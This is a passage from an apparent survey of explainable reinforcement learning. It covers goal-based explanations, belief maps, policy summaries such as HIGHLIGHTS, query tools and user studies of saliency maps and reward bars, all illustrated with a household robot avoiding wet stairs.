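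The low scores for counterfactuals are not surprising either. Raters judged them as explanations of why the car behaved as it did, but the prompt had not asked writers for an explanation and had told them that the car's new actions need not be good ones. The study is also not evidence against contrastive explanations, since the purpose prompt itself asked why the car did one thing "over different actions". Gyevnar and colleagues point out that some counterfactuals do convey a purpose. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" gives a reason for stopping, whereas "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" gives only a condition.

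Some earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one, by Celar and Byrne, a program decided whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied when told that a driver would have been under the limit after three drinks than when told that the driver was over it after five. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a system with such a simple rule as a mechanism and a car in traffic as an agent. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of responses included phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". That figure may overstate how often people referred to goals, because it also includes "need to" and "have to", which may express a constraint instead.

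The ratings did not depend on whether the writers thought the car was self-driving or driven by a person. This shows that people write about purposes as readily for a machine as for a human driver. The ratings can't establish whether readers accept explanations that cite purposes as readily for a machine, because the raters' questions always called the car self-driving.

### Agents that store their goals and beliefs

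Agents are easiest to explain in these terms when their goals and beliefs are written into them. A *belief-desire-intention agent* is a program that keeps a list of what it takes to be true, a set of goals, and plans for reaching them. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a method by Harbers and colleagues in which the agent logs all its mental states and actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals to report from the log.

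*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) sets out what such an answer can contain. The agent's goals form a tree, with the overall goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Three kinds of factor can explain an action:

- a *desire*, written D: N, where N is a goal above the action in the tree
- a *belief*, written B: C, where C is a condition that made the action possible or affected the choice
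- a *valuing*, written V: N₁ < N₂, which means that the agent prefers option N₂ to option N₁.

In the paper's example, an agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. If asked why it got the card, the agent can look higher in the tree and answer that it wanted coffee. If asked about an action it never took, it answers "I didn't".

The household robot's desire would be to reach the charger, its belief would be that the floor is wet, and its valuing would be a preference for the long route over the short one when the floor is wet. An explanation drawn from these entries is faithful if the program consults them when it chooses. But if its designers entered only the preference, the robot has no record of why the long route is better. The owner would learn that the robot prefers this route, which they could have guessed, but would learn nothing about the risk of falling.

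Beliefs matter as much as goals when an agent has to anticipate someone else. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle starts to merge in front of it. The car could instead have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to give way. A car that wants to avoid a collision might do any of these, depending on what it expects from the other driver, so an explanation needs to include that expectation as well as the goal.

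The agent should not report everything in its log. Thellman and de Graaf note that people do not want a complete account of every belief, sub-goal and rejected action. The bigger limitation is that most learned policies have no such entries to report. A neural network trained on reward turns a state into action scores, and no part of it needs to correspond to "the floor is wet" or "reach the charger". (A language model can write down a goal, but the written goal may not be what produced the action.)

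### Chains from an action to a reward

One way to explain the purpose of a learned policy's actions is to model how they lead to rewards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues start from a graph of the relevant variables in the environment. Arrows show which variables affect which, and labels on the arrows show which actions trigger those effects. People draw the graph, and the system estimates the strength of each effect from data gathered while the agent trains.

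To answer a why-question, the method starts at the action and follows the arrows until it reaches a reward. It then reports the first variable that the action changes, the last variable before the reward, and the reward itself. For the robot, the chain might run from the long route to its distance from the stairs, then to the chance of falling, and then to the penalty for falling. The owner would hear that the robot keeps away from the stairs to lower its chance of falling and avoid the penalty. For a why-not question, the method compares this chain with the chain for the other action.

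An owner can follow such a chain easily because people chose the variables. But the graph describes how the house works, and the policy doesn't use it. The explanation would be the same even if the robot had learned to avoid the stairs because of a reflection on the banister.

### The future an agent expects

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) look for the purpose of an agent's action in the agent's learning process. They call this purpose the *intended outcome*, meaning the future states that the agent expects the action to lead to. They cite Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations are about intentions.

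A trained agent's Q-values estimate future reward, but they don't show which future the agent's training led it to expect, because each Q-value combines all the possible futures into one number. A Q-value of 5 could mean a certain reward of 5, or an even chance of 10 or nothing. Reward decomposition narrows the possibilities but can still leave more than one. The −4 for falling on the short route could come from a one-in-ten chance of a bad fall with a penalty of 40, or from a four-in-ten chance of a stumble with a penalty of 10.

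Yau and colleagues prove their result with an even simpler case, in which nothing is left to chance. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between "up" and "down", and only the second choice earns a reward:

| First choice | Second choice: up | Second choice: down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

The best result is 2 whether the agent first goes up or down, so both first choices have a Q-value of 2, and there are two equally good policies, up–up and down–down. Knowing only that the starting position is worth 2 is not enough to work out which path the agent expects to follow. A program that tries to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values has the same problem, because two agents can have identical values and follow different paths.

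Yau and colleagues state the theorem for every problem with several optimal policies, but a single example proves only that no method can always recover intended outcomes from Q-values. The result also applies only to methods that use the Q-values alone. With a simulator, one could take each action, follow the policy and see where it led, as van der Waa and colleagues do. Yau and colleagues object that a simulation shows what the agent will do now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. The environment may have changed since training, the learning algorithm may have a bias, or the agent may have learned from a small, unrepresentative sample of experience.

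### Recording expectations during training

Their solution is to keep an additional record, called a *belief map*, while the agent learns. Q-learning works by repeated small corrections. After each step it moves the old Q-value a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The belief map gets the same correction, with a visit in place of the reward:

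H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1<sub>s,a</sub> + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

H(s, a) is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state-action pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The term 1<sub>s,a</sub> adds one visit to the current pair, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The table does not affect what the agent learns.

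With invented numbers that fit its Q-values, the household robot's map might look like this:

| Expected situation | Short route | Long route | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at the charger | 0.8 | 0.7 | +10 |
| Fallen down the stairs | 0.1 | 0 | −40 |
| Driving along a stretch of floor | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Q-value** | **3** | **5** | |

Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. For the short route this is 8 − 4 − 1 = 3. Yau and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the learned Q-value if the values are stored in a table, both records start at zero, and each combination of state and action has a fixed reward. The two match at the start because both records are zero, and every later correction changes both in the same proportion. The owner can now see that the robot's estimate reflects a small chance of a bad fall rather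 than frequent stumbles.

The map is still a summary, so it does not give the order of events, and a value of 0.8 for the charger could mean either a certain arrival somewhat later or a likely arrival soon. It also includes everything the agent expects, wanted or not. The robot expects to drive further on the long route, but it does not take that route *in order to* drive further. To distinguish the robot's goals from the side effects it accepts, one also needs the rewards. It also helps to compare the long route with the short one, which Yau and colleagues do by subtracting one action's map from the other's.

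The method was tested on three small problems. One test, in blackjack, compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent tended to stop drawing cards too early, and its map showed that this was because it gave too much weight to going bust after another card. A simulation with a fair deck would not have revealed this false expectation. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes to the destination, an example of the ambiguity in the proof. In another taxi position, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

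This method works best for problems small enough to fit in a table. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries and a full belief map has 9 million. A neural network can estimate the map instead, but then the guarantee of agreement no longer holds, and Yau and colleagues warn that the estimate could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They suggest recording a short list of human concepts instead of full states. A chess program could then explain a move as leading to a pinned knight. Developers would still have to start the record before training.

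### Whether a policy wants anything

Belief-desire-intention agents have entries labelled "goal", and Yau and colleagues call their table a belief map. These names leave open whether saying of a trained policy that "it wanted to avoid falling" is true, useful as shorthand, or misleading.

The best-known defence of such language comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose argument Thellman and colleagues summarise. He considers how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. Calculating what its circuits will do is hopeless, and a strong machine's program is too complex even for its designers to follow. The best hope is to treat the computer as a rational player and ask which move would serve its goal, an approach Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. Such predictions can also hold when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that someone who intends to drive home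 will still get there if the usual road is closed. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes the same case for language models, and calls the stance the best available tool for explaining their behaviour.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* sets a stricter test. A system genuinely has a goal only if the goal unites a range of its behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. The household robot's 24 trips fail this test because the rule "wet floor and full battery, so take the long route" covers all of them, including the three on which the robot drove past the wet stairs with a low battery. Someone who knew only that the robot wanted to avoid falling would have predicted those three wrongly. The case for a goal would be stronger if the robot also went round loose rugs, slowed down on ramps and kept away from ledges it had never seen, and no single rule about its inputs covered all of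 this.

The stance can also fail when the evidence is thin. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies around in Amidar and found little support for the natural assumption that the agent had learned to avoid them.

Many people who say a robot wants something may not mean it literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses the claim that people can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking it really has one. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a cartoon of Donald Duck chasing chipmunks that are after his pancakes. The viewer has to understand that Donald is angry, but need not believe that he exists. According to *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, social robots have no beliefs or desires in the everyday sense, but treating them as if they did may make dealing with them more efficient and pleasant.

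Shorthand can mislead, because listeners may draw further conclusions from it. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper, a humanoid robot, looked away. To explain what the robot did next, 19% of the viewers said it believed the person was deceiving it. That would be a belief about another mind, which such robots arguably cannot form. Those viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a resource-sharing task, so the mistake may affect how people treat a robot as well as how they describe it.

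Pepper had not explained itself in terms of beliefs, so the experiment shows that people over-attribute even without such explanations, but not whether the explanations make over-attribution worse. Thellman and de Graaf still recommend that robots explain themselves through beliefs and desires, because people use these terms anyway. They see the challenge as getting people to attribute the right ones. An owner who hears that the robot "wanted to avoid falling" might assume that it would also keep a toddler away from the stairs. "It expected a one-in-ten chance of falling there, which carries a large penalty" is clumsier but invites fewer such assumptions.

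Dennett's stance also assumes that the agent is rational, but Datteri (2026) argues that people can attribute mental states to a robot while believing that it may act irrationally. One can reasonably think of the blackjack agent with the false expectation this way. Its choice to stop drawing makes sense given what it expected, but someone who assumed that it judged the odds correctly would predict the wrong action.

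Another objection is that users may not care about a robot's mental states, since questions about them had the lowest importance ratings in the household-robot dataset of Wachowiak and colleagues. But some of those questions are about feelings, and someone who wants to know what the robot was trying to do would probably just ask "why". Why-questions rated almost as low, but perhaps because the robots mostly worked as intended. The ratings are therefore a stronger argument against a robot saying that it *fears* the stairs than against it saying that it expected a fall.

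## Patterns of behaviour and hypothetical situations

On three of its 15 trips over a wet floor, the household robot drove past the stairs. A low battery might explain one of those trips, because it could have run out on the long route. The owner may also want to know whether the robot always does this with a low battery, how often that happens, and what it would do if somebody had left a toy on the top step. These questions go beyond a single action, and the last is about something that has never happened.

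Rachum and colleagues describe a music service that recommends songs well, except that it answers a tenth of all requests with "The Final Countdown". Nothing is wrong with the song, so no single recommendation needs explaining. The operators want to know why the service plays it so often. An explanation of one listening session could depend on details of that session, and an explanation of the whole policy would mostly be about other songs. The operators need an explanation of a *behaviour*, a pattern of actions that recurs across many runs.

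### Choosing which scenes to show

People can learn what an agent usually does by watching it, but they may see little that is informative, as when a self-driving car spends an hour in a traffic jam. A *policy summary* is a short set of scenes chosen to show how an agent behaves in general. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a method that picks the scenes in which the choice of action matters most. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) does for written summaries.

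HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

The gap is small if a car arrives at about the same time whichever turn it takes, and large if the car is about to miss its motorway exit. The program runs the agent in simulation, computes the gap at every step and keeps a fixed number of clips. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. Each clip also includes what happened just before and after that state.

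The most important states may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

The household robot shows what this selection does. Suppose that with a low battery the long route has a Q-value of −5, because the robot may stop halfway:

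| Floor | Battery | Trips | Long route | Short route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Full | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Wet | Low | 3 | −5 | 3 | 8 |
| Dry | Full | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Dry | Low | 1 | −5 | 7 | 12 |

A five-trip summary would include all four low-battery trips and one other. The owner would see the robot drive past wet stairs in three of the five clips, although it does so on only three of its 24 trips. With the diversity rule, the summary would include the other kinds of trip, but the owner still couldn't tell which kinds are common. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

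The formula also gives a lot of weight to actions the agent would never take. If the robot could go through the garden, and that route were always worth −20, the gaps in the table would become 25, 23, 27 and 27. Wet stairs with a low battery would then be the *least* important situation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, had a similar problem with a version of Pac-Man that has nine actions, some of which overlap. Their agents neglected certain actions, so the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. They switched to the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, which would restore the robot's original figures. However, if two moves escape a ghost and the other seven do not, this gap is close to zero even though the moment is dangerous.

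### The original tests

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every summary had five clips of 40 states each, and HIGHLIGHTS drew its clips from 50 simulated games.

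The first experiment had 40 participants. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with five random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and random clips were enough to tell the weakest from the strongest. The opening clips were particularly misleading for that last pair, perhaps because the strongest agent took more risks early.

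A second experiment, with 48 participants, also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which adds the diversity rule to the basic method. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic method as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. The diversity rule made a significant difference only when participants compared the two weaker agents. In that comparison, they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker of the two.

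People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose more accurately between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary do not know what it has left out.

The experiments show that such summaries help people rank agents, at least when the agents act differently in important scenes. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can act alike in those scenes and still differ greatly in overall ability. For example, two Pac-Man agents might escape ghosts equally well, but one might waste most of its time between encounters. The paper therefore proposes summaries of situations in which the two agents would choose different actions.

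A summary can also omit a danger that the agent has not learned to recognise, because the gap is calculated from the agent's own Q-values. For instance, the Ms. Pac-Man agents that lost no points when a ghost caught them might rate an encounter with a ghost as unimportant. Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues added saliency maps or reward bars to the clips, but these additions would not restore a missing scene.

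### Searching recorded runs

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose the scenes themselves. The system has a library of recorded runs, and an expert decides which facts about each frame users can refer to, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". Users pick from menus how a clip should start and end, and whether something should change or stay the same in between.

The system translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The robot's owner could ask for clips that start on a wet floor away from the stairs, come near the stairs at some point and end at the charger:

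(wet ∧ away) ∧ F ¬away ∧ F G charger

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always from then on". The system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run frame by frame until it finds a match. The clip ends where this automaton stops, and a second automaton reads backwards from there to find the start. Searching is fast because the system reads each run at most twice.

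This query would find the three low-battery trips. The owner could then ask for wet-floor trips with a low battery that stay away from the stairs. If the library contains none, the pattern is probably a rule.

In a first study, 40 people recruited online trained for about ten minutes and then matched queries with clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

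The second study was a debugging task for 13 graduate students. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to hit other cars. The students watched two videos of the fault, guessed what had triggered it, and checked their guesses with ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV:

| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
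| Average score for final answers (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Students with the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |

The groups were very small, and one of the researchers sat with the students throughout. Still, three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right answer and gave it up for a vaguer one. They could not look up the cases that would have tested it, and one said that even a hundred videos would not help, "because I need to refute".

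Amitai and colleagues accept that a summary may suit people better if they want only a general impression. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to specific queries.

### Rules for when an agent acts

Clips leave the viewer to work out the rule behind them. PolicyExplainer, a program by Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, gives the rule directly. It trains a decision tree to copy the agent's policy and takes its answers from the tree. For the robot, the tree might first test whether the floor is wet and then, if it is, whether the battery is full:

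| Question | How the program finds the answer | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it take the long route? | It lists the tests that led to this action | The floor was wet and the battery was full |
| Why not the short route? | It finds the most similar state in which the agent takes that action and shows both rules | It takes the short route when the floor is dry |
| When does it take the short route? | It finds the branches for that action that cover the most states, up to three | When the floor is dry, or when it is wet and the battery is low |

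The "when" answer shows the owner that the three odd trips follow a rule. The "why not" answer is more arbitrary, because a low battery would also have sent the robot past the stairs, and a state with a low battery is as similar to the actual state as one with a dry floor. The program also ranks the branches by how many different states they cover, which may differ from how often the agent encounters those states.

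In one of the researchers' examples, a robot can carry two boxes but only carries one at a time. A user who asks when it picks up a box learns that it does so only when it is carrying nothing. This answer lets the user predict the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the robot learned not to pick up a second box.

The trees agreed with the agents' policies in at least 99% of states. Mishra and colleagues did not test them on new states, arguing that they already had access to every state. This is not true of their agent that recommends HIV drugs. Its possible states form a continuum, from which they extracted the 568 most important, so nobody knows how well the tree predicts the agent's advice for other patients. The method also needs states described in terms people understand, which rules out agents that see only pixels.

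Ten computer science students tried PolicyExplainer, and all preferred it to an earlier method's long text explanations, which some gave up trying to read. Three HIV researchers also found it easier to use. However, the study relied on ratings and comments and did not test whether participants could predict what an agent would do.

### Behaviour as a number

PolicyExplainer can say when the robot passes the stairs, but its "why" answers are about single decisions. BXRL, or behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, is Rachum and colleagues' proposal for asking "why" about the pattern itself. They define a behaviour by a function that gives every policy a number:

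m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Most of their examples average the probability of an action over a fixed set of observations. They measure tailgating, for instance, as the probability that a car does not slow down, averaged over situations where it is close to the car ahead. For the robot, the number could be the share of wet-floor runs in which it passes the stairs. The robot takes the short route past the stairs on none of the 12 runs with a full battery and all three with a low one, so m = 3/15 = 0.2.

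The calculation uses only the robot's choices in those 15 situations, so m does not depend on whether the robot falls. If the owner fits a bigger battery that rarely runs low, the robot will pass the wet stairs less often, but m will still be 0.2 because the policy has not changed. Rachum and colleagues base this on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that a behaviour is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions.

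The owner's question then becomes why m is as high as 0.2. Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting three existing methods to answer it:

- *Data attribution* would look for the training experiences that raised the number. In the robot's case, these might be trips on which the battery died on the long route.
- *Shapley values* would show how much each feature, such as the battery level, contributes to it.
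- *A counterfactual policy* would be the smallest change to the policy that brings the number to a chosen target. To reach zero, the robot would have to change what it does on a wet floor with a low battery, and nothing else.

The researchers have not yet built any of these adaptations, but they have defined a measure in a driving simulator. It uses six situations in which an agent's car crashed two steps after it changed lanes or sped up. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. It later learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes. The researchers offer this change in behaviour as a target for future methods to explain.

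The value of m depends heavily on which observations the owner uses. With equal numbers of wet-floor situations with full and low batteries, m would be 0.5 for the same policy. Different behaviours can also give the same value. A robot that ignored its battery and took the short route at random one time in five would also have an m of 0.2, but there would be no condition to discover. To tell the two robots apart, the owner would have to compute m separately for full and low batteries.

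A behaviour that takes several actions is also harder to define. If the robot chose small movements instead of whole routes, a measure based on turning towards the stairs would also count trips on which it turned back. Rachum and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with overtaking, which involves changing lanes, speeding up and moving back. One car might pull out 20 metres behind the car ahead and another might pull out at 10 metres, so a measure based on the first car could miss the second. They think much more complicated measures can solve these problems.

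### Problems that nobody has recorded

The people who wrote questions for household robots rated questions about potential problems highest. Participants in the first ASQ-IT study similarly wanted mostly to see how the car would react to critical situations, such as obstacles, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and other cars braking. The system's logic made such requests complicated or impossible to express.

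Recordings may not contain the problem either. In the debugging study, a student wrote a query hoping to see the car fail, and the experimenter had to explain that the system only returns clips in which the car does what the query describes. A search for failures can also find nothing when the risk is considerable. The robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling each time it passes the wet stairs, so there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three trips ended safely and a search for falls would find nothing. Even with 50 simulated runs, as in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, a failure that happens on average once in 100 runs has a 61% chance of never appearing. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

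For situations that have not occurred, what the agent would do is a separate question from what would happen next. Predicting the agent's action requires only the policy. A developer can give the robot's software a description of the situation, such as a camera image edited to show a toy on the top step, and see which action it selects. The prediction depends on how accurate the description is, since the policy might react differently to a real toy. Rachum and colleagues also warn that a policy's actions can be nonsensical in situations it never visits, so its response to one strange situation may reveal little about its response to another.

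Predicting what would happen next also requires a model of the surroundings that stays accurate in situations the robot has not encountered. A simulator built to test routes may contain no clothes, for example, so it cannot show what happens if the robot drops some. Some programs actively look for failures. Amitai and colleagues describe one that generates new situations to expose an agent's weaknesses, and another that searches for rare cases matching a user's specification. The second takes a lot of manual work and needs a description of the environment, which is hard to provide for an ordinary home.

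## Whether explanations help people understand an agent

An explanation can match what produced an agent's behaviour and still leave its reader no wiser. Finding out whether it helps takes an experiment with people, and researchers have run one for many of the methods described so far. They all set out to measure understanding, but they measured four different things:

| What the experiment measures | A question for the robot's owner |
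|---|---|
| Describing the strategy | How does it choose its route? |
| Predicting the next action | The floor is wet and the battery is low. Which way will it go? |
| Judging which agent is better | Which of these two robots would you rather have in your house? |
| Feeling satisfied | Did the explanation help you? |

People can do well on one of these and badly on another. An owner who has noticed that the robot goes the long way over wet floors can predict most of its trips without knowing that the stairs matter. Another owner, who knows that it avoids falls, can describe its purpose but would be wrong about the three trips with a low battery. Both have a *mental model* of the robot, a working idea of how it behaves, but each is incomplete in a different way.

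The experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their agents are small programs that play simple games. Far more capable agents exist now, but the experiments mainly tested how people read explanations.

### Describing the strategy

For the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small war game. On each map, the agent must attack whatever is in one of the four quarters of the screen. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with the health it has left.

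The 124 participants, students who had never taken a course in AI, watched the agent make 14 decisions and saw the map, the agent's action and the score. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars (a chart of the parts of each action's Q-value), and a fourth saw both. At the end, the students wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions on four basic points worth 25% each, with small additions and deductions for details.

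| Comparison of the grades | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the evidence for the reward bars is fairly strong and the evidence for the saliency maps is weak.

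The descriptions suggest what people learned from the bars. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its long-term score, 36 had seen the bars. But that statement was one of the four points in the marking scheme, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people who saw them had probably been told part of the answer already.

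Eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen the bars, which is a better sign of understanding. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned with a version of Sarsa, so its values still reflected the random moves it made during training, some of which would have hit allies. The agent never attacked an ally if it had another option, so watching it play would not have revealed the flaw. However, most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

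The saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Ten of the 15 participants who wrote about this had seen the maps. Half of all participants saw the maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the 15 to have seen them even if the maps had no effect.

Huber and colleagues gave a similar test to 133 people recruited online, using three Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards. One agent played for the normal score. Another earned rewards only for power pills, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. The third played for the normal score but paid an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Participants watched five clips of each agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for varied scenes where the choice of action matters. Half of them also saw a saliency map laid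 over the video in green. They picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and later chose the better player from each pair of agents:

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips and maps | HIGHLIGHTS clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking the important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

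The choice of clips clearly affected the object scores, but the saliency maps had no significant effect. When participants described the strategies in their own words, those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions than those who watched them without maps (2.13 against 1.50), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). It came mainly from people who wrote that the agent attended to the area right around Pac-Man.

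That observation was correct, but it was true of all three agents, so it could not help anyone work out which agent was pursuing power pills and which was avoiding ghosts. The agents apparently did not look directly at the things they were pursuing. Participants therefore had to identify the agents' goals from maps that contained almost no information about them.

Huber and colleagues also found that the maps hardly changed when the action to be explained changed. The maps moved with the video, which made them hard to follow. Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention widely, and some people thought it was good because it seemed to consider more information.

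Septon and colleagues repeated the design with reward bars instead of saliency maps, and this time the explanation of single actions helped. They analysed the answers of 127 people who saw a driving game and 159 who saw Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it prioritised neither. The bars significantly improved their answers in both games. The HIGHLIGHTS clips improved them only in Pac-Man, and only when shown without the bars.

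Septon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier study. Reward bars show the agent's expected rewards directly, whereas viewers of a saliency map have to work out how the bright areas affect its decisions. The bars also appeared beside still images, which are easier to study than a video. Finally, the task itself may have favoured the bars.

This last reason is especially important in the Pac-Man study. The researchers decided which answers were correct partly from the agents' Q-values, and the bars show those Q-values. One participant justified an answer by saying that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Participants saw the bars only for the chosen action, so they could not compare it with the alternatives, but reading off the tallest bar would often have given them the right answer.

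The driving game was a fairer test because the correct answers came from the rewards the designers had set. One agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities hard to tell apart. People answered correctly 55% of the time with the bars plus scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with the bars plus random scenes, and 26% and 18% with the two kinds of video alone.

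Amitai and colleagues used the same driving game to test COViz, which shows where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. Participants again judged which rewards each agent cared about more. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and all three kinds, each with a different agent, in the second.

| Explanation | Correct answers, study 1 (115 people) | Correct answers, study 2 (49 people) |
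|---|---|---|
| Clips alone | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, participants did significantly better with the bars and the video together than with either alone. This makes sense because the bars show what the agent expects from each action, and the video shows what that means on the road. One participant wrote that the two together helped, "but separately I was a lot more confused". Even with both, more than a third of the answers were wrong.

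The result also depended on the scenes. Amitai and colleagues had picked scenes in which the second-best action left the car much worse off a few steps later. When they repeated the study with scenes the agent often encounters, participants shown only COViz or only the bars did not always do better than guessing, though those shown both still did. Any experiment on explanations of single actions has to choose which scenes to explain, and Huber and colleagues point out that this choice can affect people's understanding as much as the explanations do. In their own study, the choice of scenes had the larger effect.

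### Predicting the next action

Anderson and colleagues also had their participants predict each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing what it did. The explanation appeared only after each prediction, so it could help only with later decisions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over time.

On four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. On three others, the group without explanations did best and the group with both explanations did worst. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which people without explanations could guess using a simple rule. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account and decided against that answer.

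The hardest decisions to predict were those that went against people's intuition, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. All four groups did no better than guessing on these. In one case, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was crucial to that decision, and the saliency maps showed how much it affected the agent. In another, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening an ally. Most of those who got it right had seen reward bars, and one of them explained that destroying a fort would earn more points.

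The group with both explanations had a lot to read. With four possible targets and six types of reward, each decision had 24 bars, and each bar had its own set of saliency maps. On every decision, the extra time this group spent was more than the extra time for maps alone and for bars alone added together. Its members also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The COViz studies gave people much less to read, with three reward types and two actions to compare. This may be why adding a second explanation helped there, although those studies also set a different task.

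*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps that show whole objects instead of patches of pixels. The method removes one object at a time from the screen and measures the change in the Q-value of the agent's action. The sign of that change lets a map show whether the object counts for or against the action. The researchers showed 40 people short videos of Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the video, and the other half saw three saliency maps of the same moments.

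The saliency group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. But the results varied widely between scenes. In one scene, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some ordinary pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry in their explanations. In the saliency group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down. The maps also helped in one other scene, and the screenshots worked better in a third.

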